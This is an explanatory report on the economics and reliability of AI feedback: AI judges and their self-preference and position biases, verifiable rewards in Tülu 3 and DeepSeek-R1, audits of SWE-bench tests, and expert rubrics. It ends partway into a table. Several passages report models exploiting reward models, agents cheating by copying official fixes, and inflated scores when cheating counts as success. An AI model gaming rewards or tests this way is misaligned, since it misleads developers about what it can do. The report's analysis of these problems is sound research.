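These results cover short summaries and chatbot replies, which ordinary raters can also judge in a few minutes. They don't settle whether AI feedback could replace an expert who needs two hours to judge a response.

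### The price of an AI judgment

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a human one. The AI estimate uses GPT-4's prices at the time, which were $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. For each label, the AI judge read 830 tokens and wrote 61 to explain its reasoning, then repeated this with the two summaries in reverse order. The human estimate uses the price of Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words, and each comparison had 304 words.

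The estimate leaves out the cost of training the raters and setting up the AI judge, but the human price still looks realistic. Stiennon and colleagues' contractors took about 1.9 to 4.6 minutes per comparison of similar summaries, so $0.67 per comparison works out to roughly $9 to $21 an hour. *JudgeLM* (2023) gives a similar price for AI judgments, about $4,000 for 100,000 by GPT-4, or four cents each.

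Prices have since fallen. Claude Opus 5.5 has a list price of $4 per million tokens read, so reading both orderings of Lee and colleagues' summaries would cost about two-thirds of a cent. But the texts have become longer. Reading a 200,000-token record of an agent run once costs about $0.80, not counting output. Like human judgment, AI judgment therefore costs more as the work gets longer, though it starts from a much lower price.

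A person reading the same record at 250 words a minute would need ten hours, which would cost $1,500 at $150 an hour. In the invented example at the start, 50,000 judgments of long expert work cost $10 million. An AI judge could read one 200,000-token record per judgment for a total of $40,000.

Judges that reread the material, run code or reason at length cost more. Twenty passes through the same record would cost $16, and grading one replicated research paper with OpenAI's o1 cost about $830. These costs already matter to research groups with small budgets. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested several commercial judges and stopped using Claude Sonnet 5 because of its cost.

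### Why developers switched

AI feedback spread while expert judgments were becoming more expensive, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other. Bai and Lee and their colleagues worked with short answers that cost well under a dollar each to judge. Their own explanations are better evidence:

- **Cost.** Lee and colleagues begin by saying that good preference labels are expensive to collect. The researchers behind *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) also give cost as a reason for using AI judges in testing.
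- **Speed.** Bai and colleagues wanted to change a chatbot's goals without collecting new human labels each time. With a constitution, the researchers can rewrite a principle and generate the comparisons again.
- **Consistency.** According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI judges, disagreement between raters makes results hard to reproduce when a developer tests models continuously. The researchers behind *EuroExec* (2026), who had executives judge AI models' business decisions, give a practical example. Other executives would give different scores, and the original ones may not be available when new models appear.
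- **Better results.** Bai and colleagues wanted a chatbot that would explain why it refused a request instead of avoiding the subject.

Another possible motive is to spare people from reading harmful text, though Bai and colleagues don't list it among their four motivations. Their method only partly spared them. Crowdworkers no longer had to label harmful answers for training, but they still wrote prompts meant to provoke such answers and took part in the final tests.

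Cost was therefore a motive for using AI feedback from the beginning, even when human judgments were cheap, but it was never the only one. A developer might use AI feedback for its speed even if human raters worked for free.

### Accuracy on specialist and long work

AI judges do best when someone gives them the right answer. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, the judge compared each result with a reference answer and agreed with people in 93% of 450 cases. It was too lenient in 22 of the 31 disagreements. The judge in *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents' memory, reached almost the same accuracy on 300 cases. These judges only had to recognise a correct answer that somebody else had already worked out.

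Without a reference answer, agreement is lower. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites agreement of just over 80% for strong judges on general chat, and notes that it depends on the task and the human raters' expertise.

Medicine is a harder test for AI judges. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared how specialists and leading AI models judged the same pairs of answers to questions that doctors had asked in practice. The AI judges generally agreed with the specialists about which model was best, but they ranked the others quite differently and reported larger differences between models. These judges would be good enough to identify the best model but not to rank the ones below it.

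Low agreement sometimes means that the question has no clear answer. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge compared research reports that other AI models had written. It agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. The study had only ten pairs of reports and 50 human judgments, so the judge's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. That range is too wide to conclude that the judge was better than an expert.

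AI judges have been studied less on long or complex work. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), most tests of AI judges use short outputs. One test that uses long outputs took most of its correct answers from an AI judge, so another judge could score well by making the same mistakes as the first.

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on complete software that coding agents had built for real users' requests. The judges could read the code and run the software. At first their scores didn't match people's well enough, so the researchers revised the judges' instructions over several rounds. The judges then agreed with the human reference scores 93.0% of the time on whether the work was usable, compared with 92.9% for human raters. On the exact grade (0, 1 or 2), they matched human raters on only some aspects of quality, such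 as the software's architecture. The researchers therefore recommend the judges as a partial substitute for people.

AI agents can also build whole tests, including the tasks and the grading. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent three hours and $200 to build a cheap test that would rank AI models in the same order as 14 established tests. The best agent's test ordered about 75% of model pairs correctly. The highest possible score was 91%, because the established tests disagree with one another. A random sample of 120 public tasks, drawn by rules that people had set, reached 68%. The agents could see some of the established tests' results while they worked, so they still relied on tests that people had designed.

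### Bias towards a judge's own outputs

GPT-5.5 was the least reliable judge in the clinical study because it strongly favoured its own answers. Its rankings had an average correlation of −0.2 with the specialists' rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. A developer that used GPT-5.5 to judge itself would have overestimated the model's medical skill.

A model that rates its own answers highly isn't necessarily biased, since the answers may be good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from answer quality by comparing the model's scores with reliable outside judgments of the same answers. If a model gives its own answers an average of 8 out of 10, an outside average of 8 indicates no bias, while an outside average of 6 means the model overrated them by two points.

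Hiding the names may not be enough to prevent this. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, which removed differences in writing style. When the models didn't know who had made a selection, they no longer favoured their own. But they scored selections higher when these were labelled as their own and lower when labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true.

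The clinical study also hid the names, yet GPT-5.5 still favoured its own answers. Written answers contain other clues, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites research linking the bias to text that seems familiar to the judge. Hiding the names probably helps, but using a judge from another developer is safer.

The order of the answers also affects the judge's choice. Lee and colleagues showed each pair to the judge in both orders. The largest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest version did so in 56%. In those cases, the choice had nothing to do with the content. Averaging the two results reduces this bias but doubles the cost.

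Other biases are harder to correct because they can be partly justified. For example, AI judges often prefer longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that in one dataset, people also gave longer summaries higher scores, and correcting for length made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. Developers therefore need some human judgments to tell whether a preference is a bias.

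### Training against an imperfect judge

An occasional mistake by an AI judge does little harm if someone only reads the scores. But reinforcement learning repeatedly rewards whatever scores highest, so a small mistake that the judge makes regularly can come to affect nearly every answer. Bai and colleagues saw this when they trained their chatbot for too long. Its replies to harmful prompts became too harsh, or most of them included stock phrases. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea, then told the user "you are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

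Bai and colleagues made several changes that seemed to help. They rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory answers and used all 16 of them, so that no single wording determined the labels. When the judge reasoned step by step, it assigned almost all the probability to one answer every time, and chatbots trained on those labels gave more extreme answers, so the researchers limited the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%. They judged most of these changes by reading samples, so it's unclear how much each one helped.

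Human labels can cause a similar problem. Crowdworkers' preferences led to the evasive answers in Anthropic's earlier models, and Lee and colleagues found useless extra symbols at the end of summaries from models trained on either human or AI feedback. With AI feedback, though, a developer can replace outdated labels without hiring anyone. Lee and colleagues also tried having the AI judge score each new answer during training, with no separate reward model to go out of date. People preferred these summaries to those from ordinary AI feedback 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length.

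An AI judge's agreement with people doesn't reliably predict how well a model will learn from that judge. When Lee and colleagues gave the judge simple instructions, the resulting reward model matched human preferences 77.9% of the time. More detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning lowered this to 74.2%, but people preferred the summaries from the model trained this way 59% of the time over those from the model trained with simple instructions. Finding this out required training both models and asking people to compare their summaries.

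### How many human labels an AI judge can save

Developers who don't fully trust an AI judge can combine its labels with a smaller number of human ones. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) calculates how many human labels this can save when a developer tests a model.

Suppose an AI judge checks 10,000 outputs and passes 80% of them. People check a random 200 outputs that the judge has also scored. The judge passes 82% of these and the people pass 76%, so the judge's pass rate is six points too high. Subtracting six points from the original 80% gives a corrected estimate of 74%.

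The AI labels are nearly free, so the uncertainty in this estimate comes mostly from the 200 human checks. If the judge nearly always agrees with people, a few checks are enough to measure its error. If the two often disagree, the developer needs almost as many human labels as without the judge. With unlimited AI labels, the share of human labels still needed is

1 − ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI scores. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better in this setting. They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the model gets its task right. The developer then still needs at least half of the human labels, however many AI labels it buys.

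The reason is that such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. Take 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad, and a judge that is right 90% of the time. It makes 100 mistakes while looking for 100 bad outputs. The formula gives these results for different kinds of mistakes:

| The judge's 100 mistakes | Outputs it rejects | Human labels needed in place of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
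| Rejects 100 good outputs | 200 | 556 |
| Rejects 50 good outputs and accepts 50 bad ones | 100 | 802 |
| Accepts all 100 bad outputs | 0 | 1,000 |

Even in the best case, half of the judge's rejections are wrong, and only people can tell which ones. In the worst case, the judge accepts everything, so it provides no information, although it still agrees with people 90% of the time.

The proof assumes that people label a random sample, that every score is pass or fail, and that nobody knows in advance how the judge's mistakes depend on the model. Letting the judge express uncertainty helps somewhat, but the same limit applies to the standard correction method. In the 2025 conference version of *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, the savings on real test data were often well below half and exceeded half mainly when leading models judged a much weaker one.

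*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that builds the AI judge's rates of false passes and false failures into the estimate. Reliable limits on those rates could further reduce the number of human labels needed, but the limits may not hold for a new model that makes different mistakes.

Using AI labels without correction is riskier. When a model correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong, the judge marks the answer as a mistake. Dorner and colleagues show that if several models get right everything the judge does, and other questions too, the judge ranks them in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. Without further assumptions, reliably ranking two models that differ by two points requires a judge that agrees with people more than 99% of the time.

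The limit of one half doesn't strictly apply when a developer compares two closely matched models, because the score is then a win rate near 50% and almost any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The formula still applies, however. If the judge's mistakes favour neither model, 80% agreement saves about 36% of the human labels, and the 66% agreement of GDPval's automated grader saves only about 10%. The test that needed 731 human judgments to confirm a 56% win rate would still need about 470 with a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time. At $200 each, those would cost $94,000.

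Disagreement between experts also limits how many labels an AI judge can save. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, so even an AI judge that predicted their choices as well as possible could save only about 42% of the labels, because the rest of the variation comes from disagreement among the experts.

If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, Dorner and colleagues' limit rises from a twofold to a twentyfold saving. A judge can be this much more accurate when a strong model judges a weak one, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. Developers usually have no stronger model to judge their newest one, so for larger savings they depend on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

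## Rewards from automatic checks of the result

A short program can check some answers, for example by comparing a maths answer with a known solution or running code against tests. Since 2024, developers have trained language models on millions of these results, which they call verifiable rewards. No person or AI judge has to read the answers, so the human work no longer grows with the number of answers. People still have to write the tasks and the checks, and a mistake in either affects every attempt that the program marks.

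### A program in place of the reward model

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The team, led by the Allen Institute for AI, kept the RLHF procedure but replaced the reward model with a program that checked the answer. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one earned none, and a penalty was subtracted from either score if the model drifted too far from its starting version. Other researchers had already done this for maths alone, but Lambert and colleagues made it one stage in training a general chatbot.

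The researchers used 29,946 prompts. About half were maths problems from two existing datasets that already contained the answers. For the rest, they combined ordinary instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a limit on length, and supplied a checking function for each type of constraint. In experiments on school maths, the model worked through the same 7,473 problems about 13 times, and the program marked every attempt.

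| Model size (parameters) | School maths | Competition maths | Following constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 84.3% → 87.6% | 42.0% → 43.7% | 81.1% → 82.4% |
| 70 billion | 93.5% → 93.5% | 62.3% → 63.0% | 82.6% → 83.2% |
| 405 billion | 94.2% → 95.5% | 59.9% → 67.3% | 85.0% → 86.0% |

These gains are modest, partly because the models had already learned from demonstrations and preference comparisons. The average over all the tests rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. Optimizing harder for the checked tasks could also lower scores on other tests. Some runs of the smallest model reached 89.4% on school maths but did worse elsewhere, so Lambert and colleagues didn't use them.

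### One training step

Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much further the method could go. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, which later appeared in the journal *Nature*, describe two models. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason from automatic checks alone, without demonstrations or preference comparisons. One step of its training went like this:

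1. The software picked 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each.
2. A program compared each final answer with the reference answer, or ran the code against tests, and gave a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The software compared each answer's reward with the average for the same question.
4. The training algorithm made the better-than-average answers more likely and the others less likely, within limits on how far the model could change at once.

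The model also earned a reward for separating its reasoning from its final answer, which the example below ignores. The comparison in the third step produces a number called the advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the answer's reward, m is the average reward for the 16 answers and s is their standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are correct, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

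| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect on the model. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, no answer's score differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

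Lambert and colleagues used an algorithm, common in RLHF, that needs a second model to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. Guo and colleagues dropped this second model because it is usually about as large as the model being trained and because such predictions are hard to make. A model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the first half of an answer is a poor guide to whether the end will be right.

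### What DeepSeek gained, and where it still used preferences

R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million checked answers. On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for American high school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7%. The answers also grew longer during training, as the model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches.

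The model already knew some mathematics before its training with automatic checks began, because DeepSeek had trained the base model on a great deal of maths and code from the web, including some pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues attribute the result to the potential of the base model, together with hard questions, a reliable check and enough computing power.

They give two reasons for not using a learned reward model on these tasks. They had seen language models find ways to score highly during large-scale training without giving better answers, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. They also avoided human demonstrations at first because they suspected that copying human reasoning would keep the model from finding better methods.

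R1-Zero was a poor chatbot, however. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, and it won only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions with an AI judge. DeepSeek trained the second model, R1, in four stages:

1. The base model learned from thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks followed, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
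3. DeepSeek trained the base model on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning answers that had passed a check for correctness, and the rest covered writing, translation and other tasks.
4. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with, in the last 400 steps, scores from learned reward models.

The reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek's own V3 model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek limited training with this reward model to 400 steps because longer runs led to the problem it had feared. In one experiment, the reward model's scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) argues that preference rewards were feasible at this point only because the earlier stages had already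 made the model's reasoning solid.

The last stage hardly changed R1's maths results but raised its AlpacaEval score from 62.1% to 87.6%. An AI judge also scores AlpacaEval, and it may share the reward model's preferences, which would inflate the gain. But R1 also did well with human voters. A week after its release, it shared first place in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between unnamed models.

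### Where the human work went

Checking the 5.3 million answers by hand would have cost about $3.6 million at $0.67 each, the price Lee and colleagues estimated for a human comparison of two short summaries. R1-Zero's answers were far longer than those summaries, so checking them would probably have cost more. By comparison, the computing for R1-Zero's training cost about $202,000, and all the training described for both models cost $294,000, not counting the base model.

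The small total also depended on human work that DeepSeek didn't have to commission. Its reasoning tasks included 26,000 maths problems from exams and competitions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, along with programming contests and bug fixes from real projects. Teachers, competition organisers and programmers had written much of this material for other purposes. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

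Contest websites often keep their tests secret, so for 7,655 programming problems DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate test inputs. The researchers then checked the tests against correct and incorrect submissions that contestants had already made, discarding any test that a correct submission failed and favouring tests that caught errors in incorrect ones.

Annotators still rewrote samples of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style. A language model imitated their rewrites to produce more, and people checked the results. Annotators also verified outputs for tasks such as writing, where no program could do so.

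Developers who want to train models on office work or large software projects buy simulated workplaces, called environments, and tasks to go with them, because they can't rely on old exams. An environment might be a copy of a website or a code repository. Barber and Denain gathered prices for Epoch AI's newsletter from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build environments. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, supplied the price for simple website copies.

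| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its check | $200–2,000 |
| One especially complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with one supplier | often six or seven figures a quarter |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. A developer pays $185 for an hour of a Mercor contractor's time, so $200 to $2,000 would pay for about one to 11 hours of work per task. That is at least as much as a GDPval review, but the developer pays it only once per task and can then check any number of attempts.

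Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the computing cost of attempts at $15 per million output tokens. Barber and Denain cite the company's estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task, which would cover 320 attempts if each took half a million tokens. A task that cost $2,000 to write would then add only $6.25 to the cost of each attempt. Having an expert judge all 320 at $200 each would cost $64,000. Mechanize argues that saving money on tasks is a false economy when each one uses so much computing, though the company sells environments and so has an interest in higher prices.

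Environments also keep their value longer than judgments of one model's answers do. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT agent and reuses them for later models. The tasks set in an environment lose their value sooner than the environment itself. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time and buying harder ones.

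In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026. $1 billion would be about 8% of Anthropic's own spending on research and internal computing, which was at an annual rate of $11.9 billion in early 2026. Anthropic may have spent more or less than it discussed, but environments are probably a substantial cost, though a much smaller one than computing.

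One founder interviewed said that "finding the experts isn't that hard," but that managing them and controlling the quality of their work is hard. Developers and suppliers worry that contractors will let a language model write the tasks, and they need people to supervise the contractors and test what they produce. The interviewees didn't describe a general shortage of experts. Their accounts suggest a different limit from the one Mercor's chief executive described, although the founders have a business reason to present quality control as the hard part.

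### Checking the checks

OpenAI's repeated reviews of coding tests show how much expert work a reliable check can take. SWE-bench takes real bug reports from open-source projects and uses the projects' own tests to decide whether a model has fixed each bug. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Many of the tests were still wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, usually tests that rejected correct solutions.

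In one problem, the tests imported a function named get_annotation, which the bug report never mentioned. A correct fix that gave the function any other name would fail. In another, the tests covered all three bugs that the original change had fixed, but the model received a description of only one.

The 59.4% applies to problems that gave a strong model trouble, so it overstates how common faults are in the whole set. It corresponds to 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems are invalid, and noted that the figure depends on how strictly one judges. The best models had solved 80.9% of the problems, so faulty tests could account for many of the roughly 95 that remained. Even a 16% fault rate would matter little for a model that solves only half the problems. Tests therefore need more careful checking as models improve.

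OpenAI then recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI checked the test. Software first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, and AI agents with access to the code examined the same tasks under a researcher's supervision. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken and the supervised AI review found 200, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test is broken.

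The two reviews differed most on tests that are too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. In training, a weak test is probably more harmful than a test nobody can pass, because it rewards bad work, while an impossible test mostly wastes computing.

Models had scored as high as 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may have been incomplete fixes that weak tests accepted, and others may have come from memory or copying. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

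OpenAI doesn't report how long its engineers took, but the number of reviews allows a rough estimate of the cost. The first screening took 5,097 reviews, the audit of SWE-bench Verified at least 828 and the audit of SWE-bench Pro 1,430. If each review took an hour and an hour cost $100, the total would be about $736,000. The first screening alone would have cost about $1,000 for each of the 500 problems OpenAI kept, which is in the middle of the price range for a new training task. Engineers had already written the code and the tests, so this money would have paid only for finding out which ones to trust.

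### One reward for hours of work

DeepSeek's automatic checks gave outcome-only rewards, which depend on the final result and not on how the model reached it. The algorithm gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so if a correct answer contains a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely. When an agent takes nine good steps and then makes a fatal mistake, training makes all ten steps less likely. Over many attempts, training tends to favor the useful steps, but this takes more computing when the attempts are longer.

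Hard tasks add to the problem because models rarely succeed at them. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2–3% of attempts before they train it on a task. At 2%, a group of 16 attempts has a 72% chance of containing no success, in which case the model learns nothing. That chance falls to 27% with 64 attempts and 8% with 128. If each attempt takes an agent three hours, 128 attempts add up to 384 hours and may yield only two or three successes to learn from.

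If every attempt at a task fails, the developer also has to find out whether the task is too hard or broken. One founder's answer was to have another person solve it without seeing the solution. For a task that takes an expert a week, this check takes another week of an expert's time, so long tasks bring back some of the human work that automatic checking removed.

Automatic checks can also be slow. DeepSeek trained R1 on relatively few software engineering tasks because running the tests slowed down the whole process. R1 solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 42.0% for the older V3 model, a small improvement compared with R1's gains in maths.

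An outcome-only reward also gives honest and dishonest successes the same score. An agent fixing a bug might find the official fix online or in a later version of the project. If 15 honest attempts fail and a sixteenth copies the official fix and passes, the copied answer gets an advantage of 3.87, the largest possible in a group of 16.

Even occasional cheating can dominate what a model learns from a hard task. If a model passes honestly in 2% of attempts and by cheating in another 4%, two-thirds of the rewards go to cheating. On an easier task that it passes honestly 70% of the time, the same amount of cheating would earn only about 5% of the rewards.

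These rates are invented, but recent tests show that models can cheat often enough to change a result. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success. A reward based only on the outcome also counts undetected cheating as success.

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that resistance to cheating was the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become better behaved over the previous year. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to find the loopholes. Even without cheating, work that passes the tests can fall short. METR found that maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed.

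### Cost or quality

Developers may have turned to automatic checks because human judgment had become too expensive, or because the checks trained better models. The first explanation has some support. Guo and colleagues say that dependence on human-written reasoning makes training hard to scale. *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an article from the investor Sequoia Capital, describes reinforcement learning as a way to use computing power to get the most out of limited expert data.

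If a qualified person earned $100 an hour and needed half an hour to compare two solutions to a hard maths problem, 66,000 comparisons would cost $3.3 million, 11 times what DeepSeek spent on computing for the training it describes.

DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of reasoning tasks because, it said, their scores could be exploited and retraining them would add cost and complexity. It did not cite the price of human labels, for which it already had a cheap substitute. It had used its V3 model to judge 66,000 pairs of answers, and could have used it to judge as many maths solutions for little more than the price of the computing.

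A small experiment by Lambert and colleagues tests this more directly. They compared training on automatic checks alone with training on the checks plus scores from a reward model. The checks alone worked better on school maths, and adding the scores made results on other tests more erratic. The experiment covered only one kind of task, but price can't explain the difference, because the team already had the reward model and the extra scores required no new human judgments.

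The size of the improvement is also a good reason to switch. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the computing used for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. The estimate rests on limited data and varies by test. In a reply to Toby Ord, who doubts that reinforcement learning scales efficiently, Epoch AI agrees that letting a model think longer is often the cheaper way to solve problems it can already solve. But reinforcement learning can also make possible new tasks that extra thinking time can't.

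Growing spending on environments fits both explanations. A developer might pay $2,000 for a task because it trains a better model, or because the alternative is to pay experts to judge hundreds of attempts.

For maths and programming contests, the evidence suggests that developers chose checks over reward models because of quality. Cost still mattered, since DeepSeek could never have paid people to mark 5.3 million answers, and its model would have learned much less from only a few thousand checks. Neither experiment rules out that a reward model trained on careful expert judgments would have worked well. The reward model that DeepSeek's model learned to exploit had been trained on an AI's opinions of general chat, not on experts' opinions of mathematics.

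For tasks with no reliable check, such as writing, DeepSeek went back to using examples annotated by people and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Developers can't avoid the cost of human judgment on such tasks by choosing a better reward unless they can specify in advance what a good answer contains.

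## Rubrics written once by experts

A rubric specifies in advance what a good answer contains. An expert lists criteria for a task and gives each one a weight, and an AI judge checks any number of answers against the list. As with automatic checks, the expert's work doesn't grow with the number of answers. But the AI judge can misapply a criterion, and it doesn't look for anything the expert left out.

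### Scoring an answer

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a medical example. A man weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the problem too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. GPT-4o wrote the rubric from this reference answer, but experts' rubrics take the same form. Four of its seven criteria are enough to show the scoring:

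| Criterion | Weight | Answer A: calculates 780 mEq and gives it all | Answer B: gives 150 mEq and explains why, with no calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Doesn't mention the risk of correcting too fast | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 9 |

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, a test of AI systems that write long research reports, use the formula

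S = Σ(w × m) / Σ(positive w)

where w is a criterion's weight and m is 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The positive weights here add up to 14, so A scores 4/14, or 29%, and B scores 9/14, or 64%.

Answer A could harm the patient but still earns 29%, because points for the calculation offset the penalty for the dangerous dose. Sharma and colleagues allow weights as low as −5 for errors that make an answer actively harmful, and a penalty that heavy would reduce A's score to zero. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than a minimum number of them.

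### When a rubric saves time

If an expert needs t hours to grade one output directly, n outputs take n × t hours. Writing a rubric takes the expert F hours, however many outputs an AI judge then grades with it, so the rubric saves expert time once n exceeds F/t. For example, if writing the rubric takes ten hours and grading each output takes two, the rubric saves time when there are more than five outputs.

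*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025), which tests AI on replicating research papers, has some of the most detailed rubrics. Two research engineers drafted each one, and an author of the original paper checked it. Each rubric is a tree that divides the replication into smaller and smaller results, until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. A branch's score is the weighted average of the branches below it. The 20 trees end in 8,316 criteria, about 416 per paper.

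Each rubric took "many tens of hours" to write. Starace and colleagues assume in their cost comparison that grading one attempt by hand takes 12 hours, but they also report that early trials took tens of hours. If a rubric takes 60 hours to write, that equals the time needed to grade five attempts by hand at 12 hours each, or two at 30. OpenAI ran 646 attempts, about 32 per paper. Grading them all by hand at 12 hours each would have taken 7,752 hours, compared with about 1,200 hours to write the rubrics at 60 hours each.

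The savings in money start slightly later because the AI judge isn't free. At $100 an hour, a 60-hour rubric costs $6,000 and grading an attempt by hand costs $1,200. With the $66 judge, each attempt saves $1,134, so the sixth attempt recovers the cost of the rubric. With o1 as the judge, at $830 per attempt, recovering it takes 17 attempts.

These calculations favour the rubric, because an expert grading by hand spends most of the 12 hours checking hundreds of criteria. Judging only which of two attempts was better might take much less time.

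ResearchRubrics took longer to make up for the time spent building it. Its builders spent more than 2,800 hours on 101 prompts with 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per prompt. One person wrote each prompt and its criteria, a second worked with the first to revise them, and a third did a final check. They had strong technical backgrounds and worked on subjects they knew, but they weren't specialists in each prompt's field. The hours cover the whole test, so the rubrics alone may have taken less time.

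If grading a report takes as long as a GDPval review (109 minutes), a rubric that takes 28 hours to write starts saving expert time at the 16th report. Sharma and colleagues tested only three systems, which produced 303 reports. At that rate, experts could have graded the reports directly in about 550 hours, a fifth of the time it took to build the test. A test like this saves expert time only if developers reuse it on many more systems. In training, a model often writes 16 answers to a prompt in a single step, so the same rubric could start saving expert time almost immediately.

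Experts also have to check the AI judge. Starace and colleagues did this by grading attempts at five papers by hand. At 12 hours each, that adds 60 hours, or three per rubric when spread over all 20. They expect more reliable judges to need less detailed rubrics, which would reduce F. The models they tried, such as o1, couldn't yet write a reliable rubric from start to finish.

### How well AI judges apply the criteria

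OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics on a larger scale, with 5,000 health conversations, most of them AI-generated. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote HealthBench's criteria. The 48,562 criteria average about 185 per physician, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion states one clear expectation and adds or subtracts points when a response meets it.

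Researchers compare an AI judge with experts using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They calculate it separately for each verdict and average the two, so a judge can't do well by always choosing the more common verdict. On PaperBench, a judge that answered at random scored 0.49.

| Test | AI judge | Agreement with people (F1) |
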